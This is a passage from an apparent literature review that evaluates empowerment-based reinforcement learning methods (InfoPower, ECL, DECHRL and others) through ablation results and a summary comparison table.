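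A model trained to reproduce the whole image uses much of its code to represent the video. InfoPower therefore rewards codes from which an inverse dynamics model can infer the robot's last action. This favors information about the robot's limbs over the video, because only the limbs reveal that action. Other terms in the objective make the code match the image and predict the next code and the reward. The reward term is needed because some things matter even if the agent can't control them, such as a moving target.

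Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that a code containing exactly the controllable part of the scene maximizes the empowerment term. Their proof doesn't rule out smaller codes that do equally well. For instance, a code containing only the positions of a robot's motors might be enough to identify its action, even though it leaves out the object the robot just pushed.

The same term also enters the policy's objective, so the design has two uses of empowerment to separate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues report up to 20% higher returns than other methods after a million steps, but those methods differ from InfoPower in several ways. A better test is to compare versions that use the same estimate of how well the code matches the image. They tried two, called NCE and NWJ after the mathematical bounds behind them. These are the returns for a walker that has to stand up:

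| Version | Return at 500,000 steps | Return at 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| NCE, no empowerment | 231 ± 39 | 485 ± 86 |
| NCE, with empowerment | 254 ± 27 | 481 ± 30 |
| NWJ, no empowerment | 280 ± 25 | 480 ± 93 |
| NWJ, with empowerment | 389 ± 20 | 624 ± 80 |
| Empowerment, no image-matching term | 282 ± 70 | 367 ± 24 |

Empowerment raised the return by 39% at the halfway point and 30% at the end with NWJ, but made little difference at either point with NCE. If the ± values are standard deviations over the experiment's four seeds, the halfway gain with NWJ is clearly significant and the final gain is just short of significance at the 0.05 level. The walker may be unusual, because across all the tasks Bharadhwaj and colleagues found NCE about as good as NWJ or slightly worse.

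Removing empowerment from the policy's objective while keeping it in the image model lowered performance, mainly in the first 200,000 steps and on two tasks with sparse rewards (balancing a pole and catching a ball in a cup). This is good evidence that the policy term helps early exploration. Adding the same term to the policies of rival methods improved them only slightly.

The benefit was largest when the background showed a recording of a similar robot. On a walking task with this background, InfoPower scored 278 after a million steps, while the best competing method scored 164. That fits the idea that the agent was learning to tell its own body from things it couldn't control.

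Without background video, InfoPower did little better than Dreamer, an established agent of the same general type. Averaged over eight tasks, it led by 23 points out of about 675 at 500,000 steps and by 13 out of about 774 at a million. It was ahead on all eight tasks at the earlier point but on only five at the later one, so any advantage was mostly early.

InfoPower took four hours to train for a million steps on one graphics processor, compared with three for Dreamer. It would therefore save time as well as data only if it reached the same performance in more than 25% fewer steps. Its small lead in the tests without distractions probably wasn't enough to make up for the slower training.

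### Empowerment inside a causal model

Some recent methods combine empowerment with a causal model, which records which variables affect which others. Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL*, present a method called ECL. It works in three stages:

1. The agent learns to predict its environment and builds a map of the causal links.
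2. An exploring policy gathers more data to improve the map.
3. A planner uses the finished model to do the task.

The method uses empowerment in its second stage, where the exploring policy in theory maximizes the difference between two empowerment estimates, one from a model that uses the causal map and one from a model that doesn't. In practice, Cao and colleagues keep only one term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions, so the policy looks for actions for which those predictions differ. An action with a large effect that both models predict equally well gets no reward, which makes this reward closer to a novelty bonus than to empowerment.

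The exploration seems to improve the causal map. In the hardest of three simulated chemistry environments, ECL found 97% of the true links, compared with 92% for CDL, an earlier method that tests for links in the same way. Both were almost perfect in the two easier environments. The evidence for faster learning is weaker. In the hardest environment, ECL's predictions were most accurate after 600,000 training steps, while CDL trained for 500,000. At 500,000 steps, the two were about equally accurate.

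In the third stage, Cao and colleagues add a curiosity bonus, not empowerment, to the task reward. The agents did best when this bonus had a weight of 1. With a weight of 0, which removes the bonus but keeps the exploration from the second stage, ECL earned about as much task reward as CDL.

Cao and colleagues take this as support for the way they learn the model. It is also close to a null result for empowerment, because ECL lost its advantage in task reward over CDL when the curiosity bonus was removed. With four seeds, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. In the two environments where Cao and colleagues measured computing time, ECL took less than 10% longer than CDL.

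*DECHRL* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks where actions take effect after a random delay. In one task, based on Minecraft, the agent has to collect wood and stone, make a stick and then a stone axe, and use the axe to mine silver ore. DECHRL learns the causal links and the distribution of the delays, then trains a separate policy for each subgoal. Empowerment here is the information that the choice of subgoal gives about a later state, averaged over the possible delays.

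This design includes the most direct test, in which Zhao and colleagues removed only the empowerment term from the method. They ran five seeds on the silver ore task, with delays of up to four steps and little randomness.

| Subgoal | Success rate with empowerment | Success rate without |
|---|---|---|
| Get stone | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.99 ± 0.01 |
| Make a stone axe | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.83 ± 0.17 |
| Get silver ore | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.93 ± 0.00 |

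Empowerment made almost no difference to the easy subgoal and seemed to help with the harder ones. The largest gap, for the axe, isn't significant if the ± values are standard deviations between seeds. The figures are also hard to interpret because, without empowerment, the agent got ore more often than it made the axe it needs to get ore. The two rates probably come from different stages of training.

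Zhao and colleagues describe the gain as faster learning, but success rates don't measure learning speed. They also ran the test in only one of their delay settings, and they didn't give the version without empowerment another exploration bonus. With a novelty bonus, that version might have done as well.

Much of DECHRL's wider lead over other methods comes from its model of the delays. In a separate comparison, a version with the learned delays but no empowerment beat every other way of handling delays that Zhao and colleagues tried. On a task that ends with smelting iron, the full method did slightly worse than CDHRL, an earlier causal method, when delays were short and fairly predictable, but did better than CDHRL as delays became longer or more random.

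### The results side by side

For each study, the table uses the comparison that comes closest to isolating empowerment.

| Study | Form of combination | Baseline | Gain | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leibfried and colleagues, EAC | Joint objective | SAC | Faster early learning on three pendulum tasks and Ant | No consistent improvement |
| Leibfried and colleagues, ACIE | Bonus added to the reward | SAC | Faster early learning on three pendulum tasks, Hopper and Humanoid | No consistent improvement |
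| Massari and colleagues | Bonus added to the reward | Same agent without a bonus | About a tenth of the steps in one task, little or no gain in two | More successful runs in the three-room task |
| Bharadhwaj and colleagues | Term in the image model and the policy's objective | Closest version without empowerment | 39% higher return halfway through training with NWJ, little with NCE | 30% higher with NWJ, none with NCE |
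| Cao and colleagues | Exploration before the task | CDL | Better causal map in the hardest chemistry environment | About equal without the curiosity bonus |
| Zhao and colleagues | Training signal for subgoal policies | Same agent without empowerment | Speed not measured | Silver ore success of 0.99 instead of 0.93 |
| Rasheed and colleagues | Bonus added to the reward | Same agent without a bonus | 17% to 29% fewer episodes | Not compared, since training counted as finished near the optimum |
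| Garg and colleagues | Bonus for the best state on a trajectory | Same agent without a bonus | Faster learning in five of nine combinations of task and data | Higher success in the same five |
| Schneider and colleagues | Pre-training on empowerment | Training from scratch | Faster with REINFORCE, actor-critic and DQN, but not PPO, leaving out pre-training steps | Better with DQN |
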